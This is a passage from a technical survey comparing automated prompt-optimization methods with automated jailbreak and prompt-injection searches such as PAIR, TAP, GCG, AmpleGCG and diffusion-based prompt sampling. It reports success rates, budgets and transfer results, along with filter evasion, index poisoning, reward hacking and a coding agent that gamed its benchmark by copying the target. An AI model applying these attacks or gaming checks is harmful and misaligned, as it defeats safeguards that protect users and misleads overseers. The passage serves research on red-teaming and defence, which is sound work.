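GEPA used most of its runs to check candidate prompts rather than to learn from mistakes. It also works on models with private weights, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, where it raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimizer, reached 58.7.

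### The same search with the reward reversed

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's reward to find prompts that made the model do worse. The new prompt could not contradict the task and had to keep all the information needed to solve it, but it could include extra material such as trivia. A prompt found using contest problems from 2022 to 2024 reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 contest from 76% to 10%.

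The prompt the search selected mixed harmless facts about honey, rivers and dolphins into the ordinary instructions. Most responses then ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that trivia makes the model worse at maths, but it shows that the same program can find a damaging prompt when the sign of its objective is flipped.

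Answer format can matter just as much when the search runs forwards. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested GEPA on a DeepSeek model with 500 maths problems, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer and specified details such as exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had narrowly failed to match the expected ones now matched. GEPA also did better than a newer method, SkillOpt, though that comparison was exploratory.

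Other work from 2026 mostly builds on GEPA. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) extends it to teams of models by improving one model's prompt at a time. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) and *P^2O* (2026) combine it with training the weights. In one run from *P^2O*, GEPA's best score stopped rising after about eight iterations.

### Rewriting requests until one works

The PAIR attack (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*) resembles OPRO but has a different goal. An attacker model rewrites a forbidden request, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and tries again. PAIR ran 30 conversations per request with up to three attempts in each, so it used at most 90 queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG.

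PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna-13B, 73% to Gemini Pro and 48% to GPT-4, but only 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 in this test, compared with 68% in the COLD-Attack experiments, which used different requests and a different judge.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) adds branching and pruning, which makes its method, TAP, a beam search over whole prompts instead of tokens. In each round, TAP writes several variations of each remaining prompt and uses an evaluator model to discard the off-topic ones before sending the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores each reply from 0 to 10, and TAP keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round (*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, 2026).

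On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests using an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% using 37.7. Branching accounts for most of the extra success. Without it, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

Nasr and colleagues took their search method directly from prompt and program optimization. They name as inspirations GEPA and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of earlier prompt injections with their results and proposes new ones. The program groups attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, which preserves variety much as GEPA's selection rule does. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the exact evolutionary algorithm matters much, though they tried only two.

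They also compared this search with their human contestants on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries. Each scenario was solved by at least one person, but many people were trying and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### Judges, budgets and partial credit

Both uses need a way to score attempts, but the scores differ in quality and cost.

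| Method | What it proposes | What it scores | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | New instructions | Accuracy on about 260 problems | 1,600 instructions |
| GEPA | Rewritten prompts | Task score, with written feedback | 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task |
| GCQ | One-token changes | Probability of a target string | Up to 20 cents for 86% success |
| PAIR | Rewritten requests | A judge's yes or no | Up to 90 queries per request |
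| TAP | Several rewrites of each prompt | An evaluator's mark from 0 to 10 | About 29 queries per request on GPT-4 |
| Nasr and colleagues' search | Rewritten injections | A critic's mark from 1 to 10, with written feedback | Up to 800 queries per scenario |

A search can overfit even when a task has known answers. OPRO's accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher on its training problems than on new ones. An attacker usually has to rely on another model's judgement instead. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority 88% of the time but wrongly counted 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly counted 7% of them but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard to be conservative, so PAIR probably discarded some prompts that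 had worked.

Attack budgets look small partly because the search ends after one success on one request. Each candidate for a task instruction or a universal trigger has to be tested on a sample of inputs. Hayase and colleagues searched for one suffix that would stop OpenAI's moderation filter from flagging harmful text, and had to score each candidate on 20 strings. After 2,000 requests they had a suffix that got past the filter on 99.2% of new strings, although the filter missed about a third of the strings even without it.

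Testing on many inputs combines yes-or-no results into a finely graded score. With 260 problems, one more right answer raises the score by about 0.4 points, so the search can build on small improvements. An attacker working on a single request gets one yes or no, and at first the answer is nearly always no. If a change raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, a single try will almost never reveal it. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score essentially makes the search random. They therefore give the target's replies to the proposing model and have a critic model score them. PAIR's verdict is also yes or no, but its attacker model receives the reply too, which shows whether the target refused outright or partly complied.

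### What the proposing model would never write

Prompts proposed by a language model stay readable because the model picks tokens to which it assigns high probability. PAIR and TAP therefore need no fluency term in the loss, and a perplexity filter has little to detect in their prompts. Such a filter easily catches GCQ's random-looking triggers, as Hayase and colleagues acknowledge.

Readable prompts are also easier to check. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) uses GEPA to improve a software agent's prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 195. The added text contained details of particular training tasks, which helps explain why the prompt transferred badly to other tasks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GEPA to study reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The exploit is written in the prompt instead of hidden in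 the weights.

Such a search can find only text that the proposing model would write, a drawback Ben-Tov and Sharif note. In the COLD-Attack experiments, GCG's suffixes on Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,740. A 20-token text with that perplexity has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁵. A particular readable text of the same length with a perplexity of 25 is also improbable, at about 10⁻²⁸, but a great many readable texts may serve the same purpose, and the model needs to write only one. If only a few odd strings work, the model will almost certainly never produce them.

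When Yang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to make the model's choices more random, the model more often ignored the earlier instructions and the scores stopped improving steadily. When they lowered it, the model sometimes repeated one instruction for dozens of steps. The choice of model also affects which instructions the search tries. In their tests, PaLM 2-L wrote short phrases, while GPT models wrote long, detailed sentences.

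The limit matters more when the model must produce an exact output than in an ordinary jailbreak, where many different prompts may work. The genetic version of AutoDAN is designed to produce natural-looking jailbreaks. Hayase and colleagues adapted it to try to make Vicuna-7B output 574 exact harmful strings, but it succeeded once in one mode and never in the other.

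## Models trained to write prompts

PAIR and GEPA use language models to propose prompts but don't update those models' weights, so each new request or task needs a new search. Amortized search instead trains a model to write the prompts. The training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each new prompt takes only as much as generating a few dozen tokens.

Suppose training takes T hours, a separate search takes S hours per request, and the trained model takes s hours per request. Training saves time overall after T / (S − s) requests. If training takes 100 hours, a search takes one hour and the trained model takes a few seconds, that is about 100 requests. Training is therefore worthwhile for a developer who wants to test thousands of requests, but not for someone with only one.

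### Reinforcement learning for useful prompts

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early method, trains a network to find one good prompt and then discards the network. It adds a small trainable layer to distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. This network writes a prompt token by token, another model attempts the task with it, and the result determines the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the layer to make high-reward prompts more likely. The layer's weights are continuous, and training needs gradients only through the small network, so the model doing the task can be a black box.

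Deng and colleagues rewarded the network for the gap in probability between the right label and its closest rival, with a large bonus when the right label was the most probable. If the reward were only the probability of the right label, the network could find a prompt that makes one label very probable for every input. Wallace and colleagues looked for this effect in a universal trigger, but such a prompt is useless for classifying text.

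The researchers trained on 16 examples per class and tested five-token prompts on seven sentiment and topic datasets. Average accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 68.6% for handwritten prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt. The best prompts were often gibberish. On a task that changes a sentence's sentiment, allowing only fluent prompts reduced the prompts' perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but also reduced the score for preserving the sentence's content from 72.1 to 52.4.

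*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) comes closer to amortized search because its model is trained once and can then rewrite any image prompt a user types.

### Trigger generators

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, trained a model to generate jailbreak suffixes, using the many suffixes that each GCG search tests and discards. On 30 requests to Llama 2, the suffix with the lowest loss worked 20% of the time. When they tried all the others that the search had tested, at least one worked for 77% of the requests.

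They traced many of the failures to the first token of the target string. Suppose a ten-token target has a loss of 3 on its first token and 0.01 on each of the others. The average loss is only 0.31, but the first token has a probability of about 5%, so the model will probably start with a word such as "Sorry" and then refuse.

Liao and Sun trained their generator on successful suffixes for 318 requests, then tested it on 100 others, again with Llama 2 as the target:

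| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate | Time for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches, keeping every suffix | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one universal search | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, one universal search, keeping the best suffixes | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The separate searches did so badly partly because 56 of the 100 requests came from a group on which they had already failed. The six minutes also exclude the time needed to make the training data by running GCG on 445 requests, which would take about 540 hours at the speed in the first row. The universal search took six hours of computing to produce a list of suffixes that worked almost as well, so the generator makes sense only for someone who needs very many new suffixes.

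In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a generator of readable suffixes without using the target model's gradients. Training alternates between searching for suffixes that improve on the generator's suggestions and fine-tuning the generator on the results. The trained generator writes a suffix in seconds, about 800 times faster than earlier optimization methods. Fine-tuning a target model on the generator's output made the target harder to jailbreak. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), defenders now commonly use reinforcement learning to train models that write prompt injections, then use the injections in adversarial training.

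### Investigator models

Finding a prompt that produces a given response is much harder than getting a response to a given prompt. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) uses this asymmetry to train "investigator models". It collects a target model's responses to ordinary prompts, then trains the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. One experiment used a million such pairs.

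After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic that often fail to produce the exact response. A second stage uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse examples. The investigator writes several prompts for one response, and the program checks which of them makes the response more probable. Training then lowers this loss:

−log σ( β [ log p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺) − log p(x⁻)/p₀(x⁻) ] )

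Here x⁺ is the better prompt, x⁻ is the worse one, p is the investigator's current probability for a prompt, and p₀ is its probability before this round of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the investigator's probabilities can move from p₀. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better prompt and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22.

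An investigator model trained with DPO tends to settle on one strategy, asking the target model to repeat the text. "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps" both elicit "over the lazy dog", but the second prompt reveals more about what the target has memorized. Li and colleagues therefore trained a series of investigators, each penalized for prompts that the earlier ones would probably have written.

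The goal can also be a description of a behaviour instead of an exact text. One model then writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator writes a prompt to elicit that response. In one test, the described behaviour was supporting the myth that red capes anger bulls. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target model replied that the cape's colour and movement stimulate the bull's instinct to charge.

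The investigators succeeded on 85.2% of 3,600 descriptions of this kind, with 25 attempts at each. Investigators given only the first stage of training reached 81.7%, so the later stages added little on this task. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, also served as the judge, which makes these figures less certain.

An investigator trained against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on all 50 harmful requests tested. The same method succeeded on at most 28% of them against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its training prompts came from real conversations, which may include human-written jailbreaks. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude. Much of the success on the closed models may therefore have come from imitating human-written jailbreaks.

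### Running a model backwards

An investigator needs special training because an ordinary language model generates text only from left to right. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines a diffusion model as one that learns to reverse a gradual corruption of its data. In the language models discussed here, the corruption consists of masking random tokens, which the model learns to predict from the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps. Its training therefore directly teaches it to fill blanks like the one in "The ___ has eight legs", for which COLD needed gradient descent.

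If the training text contains prompts followed by responses, the model learns which ones go together. Someone can then mask the response and keep the prompt, as in an ordinary chat, or keep the response and mask the prompt. Suppose there are only two possible prompts, and these are the probabilities of each combination:

| Prompt | With the response "Kumquat" | With any other response |
|---|---|---|
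| "Name a fruit" | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| "Name a small citrus fruit" | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Reading across a row gives the forward direction. "Kumquat" follows the request for a citrus fruit 20% of the time (0.04 / 0.20) and the general request 1.25% of the time. Reading down the "Kumquat" column gives the backward direction:

p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. If the response is "Kumquat", the probability that the prompt was the request for a citrus fruit is 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. The general request rarely produces "Kumquat", but it still comes up 20% of the time because it is a common prompt. Backward sampling therefore yields prompts that often accompany the response, and someone still has to test which of them reliably produce it.

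A left-to-right model trained on whole conversations also assigns a probability to every cell of such a table. But it can't sample directly from a column, and a real table would have far too many rows to go through.

### Attacks by sampling

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, used this ability for jailbreaks. They fixed the beginning of a compliant answer and let an existing diffusion model, LLaDA-MoE, fill in the prompt. This required no further training and no access to the target. If each sampled prompt has a probability a of working on a particular request, the chance of at least one success in N independent samples is:

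1 − (1 − a)ᴺ

With a = 0.002, the chance of at least one success is 18% for 100 samples and 98% for 2,000. The formula applies to one request at a time, and requests differ in difficulty. If a is 0.01 for half the requests and 0.0001 for the rest, 2,000 samples per request succeed on nearly all of the first half but only 18% of the second, or about 59% overall.

The researchers drew 2,000 samples for each of 100 harmful requests and tried them on six open models. Three were versions of Llama 3 that other groups had hardened against attacks, each with a different method. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training, circuit breakers redirect activations that lead to harmful text, and MixAT trains on a mixture of discrete and continuous attacks. The table compares the samples with 2,000 random changes to the characters of each request and GCG searches run directly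 on each target.

| Target | Diffusion samples | Random character changes | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama 3 with latent adversarial training | 98% | 6% | 20% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 100% | 77% | 8% |
| Llama 3 with MixAT | 88% | 2% | 1% |

Random changes did just as well on the ordinary models, so those results provide little evidence about the diffusion model. The hardened models are a better test. On these, 2,000 paraphrases from a left-to-right model without safety training succeeded on 59%, 41% and 20% of requests. Rewording a request many times therefore explains part of the success, but working backwards from the response adds a good deal.

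Counting an attack as successful if any of 2,000 tries works also requires a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly marked one harmless reply in a thousand as harmful, it would have an 86% chance of reporting at least one false success in 2,000 harmless replies. With a different judge, the success rates on the three hardened models fell to 82%, 91% and 45%. On two of the models, the rate was still far above that of random changes.

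Lüdke and colleagues also tried 100 samples per request on GPT-5, with its thinking set to the minimum. They succeeded on 53% of requests, compared with 13% for random character changes and 4% for GCG suffixes found on Llama 3. More samples would probably have raised the figure, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how a varies between requests.

Generating the samples took orders of magnitude less computation than the competing searches, except for random character changes, which require almost none. This comparison excludes the target model's replies. Testing 2,000 samples for each of 100 requests takes 200,000 replies, which cost money on a hosted model and could alert the provider.

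The paper also gives a lower bound on a:

a ≥ q − ε

Here q is the share of prompts that would work on the target with a safety margin, among those that accompany the response in a reference distribution such as the training data. The margin allows for differences between the target and the reference. ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the reference and the diffusion model give to any set of prompts. If q is 0.01 and ε is 0.008, then a is at least 0.002. If ε is larger than q, the bound guarantees nothing. Working prompts may be rare, in which case the bound is useful only if the diffusion model matches the reference very closely. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

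### Limits and later versions

Instruction tuning, which trains a diffusion model to answer questions, largely removes its ability to work backwards from a response to a prompt. Lüdke and colleagues therefore used base models, without this training, and suggest that developers could withhold them. Models with less pretraining also did worse. Against MixAT, the success rate was 5% for a model trained on 580 billion tokens, 80% for one trained on 2.3 trillion, and 88% for LLaDA-MoE, which was trained on 20 trillion. The weakest model had also begun as a left-to-right model, so the amount of training text may not explain all of the gap.

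Defenders can train on the same samples. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) combined them with small adversarial changes to the token embeddings. The success rate of diffusion-written prompts fell from 98% to 32% on Llama 3 8B and from 99% to 14% on Qwen 2.5 14B. The models also became less helpful on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with Llama 3's score falling from 66% to 46% and Qwen's from 75% to 46%. On Llama 3, training with the embedding changes alone reduced helpfulness just as much but left the attack's success rate at 88%.

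Attackers can also train the model that writes the prompts. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to a diffusion model over several cycles, using a judge's harmfulness scores to choose the better prompt in each pair. The evaluation set a stricter threshold for success and allowed 512 tries per request. Across eight targets, some with an external filter, the trained model succeeded on 35% to 97% of requests, the untrained method on 12% to 68%, and AmpleGCG on 0% to 25%. Training needs only the target's replies, but the untrained method has the advantage of not contacting a model before the attack.

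The researchers also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a hosted model with a content filter, using 128 tries per request. A prompt writer trained against Qwen succeeded on 92.5% of requests, compared with 27.5% for the untrained method. One of the researchers labelled a sample of the replies by hand without knowing which attack had produced them. Compared with these labels, automated judges overstated success by as much as 213% in some tests, which would make a true rate of 20% look like 63%. After correction, the trained model still did much better than the untrained method.

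Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) object in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that pure sampling gives the attacker little control and often fails on difficult targets, so the attacker has to repeat the whole process many times. They put the diffusion model inside a greedy search like GCG's. The diffusion model proposes replacement tokens that fit the surrounding text, and the search uses the target's token probabilities to choose which one to keep. This method doesn't need gradients, but it again requires a separate search for every request.

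There is still little evidence on diffusion models as attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed found only four published papers that use them against text models, compared with 18 against image classifiers.

### Use for ordinary prompts

Lüdke and colleagues say that their theory also applies to ordinary prompt engineering, though they leave the experiments to future work. The formula carries over because *a* can also be the chance that a sampled prompt produces a good summary. Someone who has one example of the output they want, such as a product description in a certain style, could hold that text fixed and sample prompts for it.

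An instruction for a repeated task is harder to find this way. A prompt for sorting customer complaints has to produce different answers for different complaints, but a prompt sampled from the answer "billing" may just be a request for that word. One possible remedy is to give the model several complaints with their correct labels and mask only the instruction they share. The user would still have to test the sampled instructions on new complaints, as OPRO and GEPA do.

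## How far methods carry over between uses

The use of diffusion models to write ordinary prompts is still mostly a prediction. Ben-Tov and Sharif claim more broadly that discrete search methods "solve an identical algorithmic problem" whatever people use them for. If so, a method that does well at one task should do well at others. The search procedure does largely carry over, but an attack also depends on the choice of target string and the text around the trigger, and a trigger that works on one model often fails on another.

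### The same ranking on two tasks

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method looked for a 20-token suffix that would make a target string agreeing to a harmful request more probable. They tested 15 requests on each model, with three random starting points per request, for a total of 180 comparisons. Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (floating-point operations, a hardware-independent measure of computation), roughly what GCG uses with its original settings. They ranked the methods in each comparison by the lowest loss reached, then averaged each method's ranks.

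Two variants of GCG had the best average ranks. PAL, which draws its candidates slightly differently, scored about 3, and MAC, which averages the gradient over successive steps, scored about 3.5, compared with about 4.5 for GCG itself. A difference in average rank had to be at least 1.48 to be statistically significant, so PAL's lead over GCG is only just significant and MAC's could be due to chance.

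RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, roughly matched GCG with an average rank of about 5. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a similar result for attacks on AI agents, which use tools such as email on a user's behalf. On two groups of tasks, GCG succeeded about 25% of the time with gradients and about 33% with random proposals. Both searches still need the probability of the target string, which isn't available for many hosted models.

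HotFlip came last by a clear margin. The early relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, also did poorly, as they had in the original GCG experiments by Zou and colleagues, where neither method elicited an exact target string. Two beam searches also did poorly, but they stop after writing 20 tokens, so they used only a small part of their compute budget. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the methods at smaller budgets, the beam searches ranked higher but still behind PAL, RAL and MAC.

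Another model also scored the replies for harmfulness, which gave a second ranking. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's places in the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings of the 14 methods by loss and by judged success had a correlation of 0.90, the same as if each method's place differed by about 1.8 between the two rankings.

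Ben-Tov and Sharif then repeated the comparison on a different task, poisoning a search index. Many search tools use an embedding model to turn queries and documents into vectors, then return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. An attacker can add a passage to the collection and attach a trigger that moves its vector closer to those of the targeted queries. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the passage's vector and the average vector of those queries. On four embedding models, the ranking of the 14 methods correlated at 0.94 with the jailbreak ranking, equivalent to each method moving by about 1.4 places. PAL, MAC and GCG led again, even though they were run with the settings from the jailbreak test.

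These results are good evidence that the ranking depends little on anything specific to jailbreaks. An embedding model writes no reply, so the search does not have to overcome refusals or produce a target string. But poisoning an index is also an attack, and like jailbreaking, it does not require readable text or correct answers to many different questions. The results are therefore weaker evidence about which methods would write the best prompts for a task like sorting customer complaints.

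Ben-Tov and Sharif also applied individual methods to new tasks. They used GCG to recover prompts from pictures, as Wen and colleagues had done with PEZ. For one picture, the five-token result was "tiny cup floating cat dragon". They also adapted a random search from the jailbreak literature to attack an OpenAI embedding model available to them only through its public interface. They added ten passages to a collection of eight million, and at least one appeared in the top ten results for most new queries about Harry Potter. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, researchers who study index poisoning mostly still use weaker methods because each group's code is tied to its own problem.

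### Methods developed on random tokens

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested how well methods carry over from a task unrelated to safety. They gave AI coding agents 33 published search methods with their scores, and a fixed compute budget, and had the agents repeatedly write and test new versions. The task was to find a 15-token input that made a model output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning or pattern to exploit, so a method should succeed only if it searches well.

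The input had room for the whole target, so the GPT-5.5 agent started its search from a copy of the target. This version's average loss on new targets was 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the best method by Claude Opus 4.6. But on a real prompt-injection task, it did worse than the best earlier method after tuning.

The legitimate improvements carried over much better. The agents developed them on three models with about seven billion parameters each, and Panfilov and colleagues then tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. An attack succeeded if it made the model output "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best methods from two of the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, each succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even with automatically tuned settings. In a separate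 experiment, agents found stronger attacks on an open safety classifier, but they developed those on the classifier itself.

Most of the gains came from recombining known methods and tuning their settings. Claude's best method combined variants of Hu and colleagues' relaxation, which gradually reduces the number of tokens sharing a position, with a known way of rescaling gradients. Claude then made dozens of changes to the method's settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. When Claude started with only GCG instead of the full library, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library.

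GBDA and PEZ, two early relaxations, performed poorly in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking. Because the ranking did not include Hu and colleagues' relaxation, which succeeded, it does not establish that relaxations in general are weak.

Even within the random-token task, a method's advantage did not carry over to every model. Claude's best method had an average loss of 1.85 over five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. On Llama-2-7B, however, Claude's method had a loss of 4.49, while GCG had 4.15 with its original settings and 3.05 after tuning.

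Some methods that do well on jailbreaks also did badly here. To make the comparison fair, Panfilov and colleagues removed parts designed for jailbreaks or readable text, such as penalties for refusal phrases and rewards for fluency. COLD-Attack, which had roughly matched GCG on some chat models, came last without these parts. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a low rank on this task does not mean a method is weak, since the method may rely on the parts they removed.

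The four gradient-free methods in the library also did much worse than GCG, with average losses above 10 compared with 4.43. They did not include RAL, which had matched GCG on jailbreaks, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Random changes may be enough to find a jailbreak but not an input that produces ten particular random tokens, possibly because many suffixes can make a model agree to a request, while very few 15-token inputs produce those exact tokens.

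### When a language model does the searching

The high correlations apply only to methods that search token by token. Ben-Tov and Sharif left out searches in which a language model proposes whole prompts, such as PAIR and TAP, and these can change the ranking.

Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG and TAP to attack agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team messages. They tested 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which a program checked by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 24%. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per search compared with 1.5 for GCG. Hofer and colleagues suggest that TAP's plain-language instructions exploit the agent's tendency to follow instructions, while GCG's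 search was unstable with the compute they had.

TAP's advantage depended heavily on the model that generated the proposals. When one injection had to work on many tasks, TAP succeeded 45% of the time with GPT-5 but only 11% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. For injections written for a single task, the difference was much smaller, 45% compared with 37%. Using a more capable language model can therefore improve the search, even though its developer may have built it for other purposes.

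### The target string and the text around the trigger

A search can work well and still optimize for the wrong target. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this by keeping the search procedure fixed and changing other parts of a jailbreak one at a time. They searched for suffixes on Gemma-3-12B, then attached each suffix to 100 new harmful requests and had a model score the replies.

Replacing the standard agreeing phrase with the opening of a real answer raised the median score more than 1.5-fold. The answer came from a copy of the same model with its tendency to refuse removed. Alternative losses and added loss terms gave no consistent improvement when the search used one request at a time.

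The target string matters because a model can agree in many ways. If the target is one particular way of agreeing, the loss has two parts:

−log P(target) = −log P(agrees) − log P(target | agrees)

Suppose a trigger gives the model a 50% chance of agreeing. If the model uses the chosen phrase in only 0.1% of the replies that agree, the loss is 0.7 + 6.9 = 7.6. If it uses the phrase in 40% of them, the loss is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. With the rare phrase, the search can lower the loss a lot by changing the model's wording without making the model more likely to agree.

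Hofer and colleagues also found that, for agents, targeting a plain sentence in which the agent says it will perform an action worked better than targeting the exact command for that action in the strict format the software expects.

The text around the trigger can matter even more. When Ben-Tov and Sharif placed their triggers inside a long jailbreak template that other researchers had written by hand, every trigger scored above 60%. Even an unoptimized string of twenty exclamation marks scored 72% inside the template, compared with 2% when added to the plain requests. In the searches on single requests, optimized triggers raised the average by at most about six points. Some searches on ten requests at once produced triggers that did worse in the template than the exclamation marks.

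Someone who compared only the complete attacks could easily credit the search for success that came from the template. The same problem can arise in prompt optimization if the starting prompt already contains a good instruction. Testing the fixed text without the optimized part addresses the problem in both cases.

Whoever runs the search must also choose where to place the trigger. On one group of agent tasks, Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimize 30 tokens added to the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeded about 14% of the time with half the tokens on each side of the instruction, 8% with all of them before it and 3% with all of them after it.

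### Triggers that fail on other models

Applying a method to another model is different from reusing a trigger it found on the first. Panfilov and colleagues ran their new methods from scratch on Meta-SecAlign, with full access to its gradients. An attacker without that access has to rely on a surrogate model.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found jailbreak suffixes using Vicuna and other open models, then tried them on commercial models. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that Vicuna was a good surrogate for OpenAI's models because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers.

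Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches and tested the resulting triggers on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. On average, the triggers had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or on two other models whose developers had used human or AI preferences in safety training. Triggers found on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

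These models were also hard to attack directly. Triggers that Meade and colleagues found on the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. The small increase was partly due to the limits of search methods at the time, since Hu and colleagues' relaxation method later succeeded on nearly all requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, using a separate search for each request. A model's resistance to one search method is therefore only weak evidence that it will resist the next.

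Hofer and colleagues provide more recent figures for agents. They took GCG triggers that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models:

| Model | Triggers made for one task | Triggers made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used for the search | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
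| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The triggers kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times larger, but mostly failed outside it. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, however, the injections worked in about 5% of trials, and injections made for many tasks worked at least once on 30% of the task combinations.

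Attacks do not always transfer between models from the same developer either. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks evolved against one generation of Google's Gemma models succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on that generation, but only 1.4% to 7.9% on others. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have made transfer look far more common. Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 failed to refuse about half of the transferred attacks, but a judge found most of those replies harmless.

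Attacks written by people can transfer between models much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Injections that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. This is a problem for an attacker who uses a surrogate, because the surrogate is often easier to attack than the hosted model.

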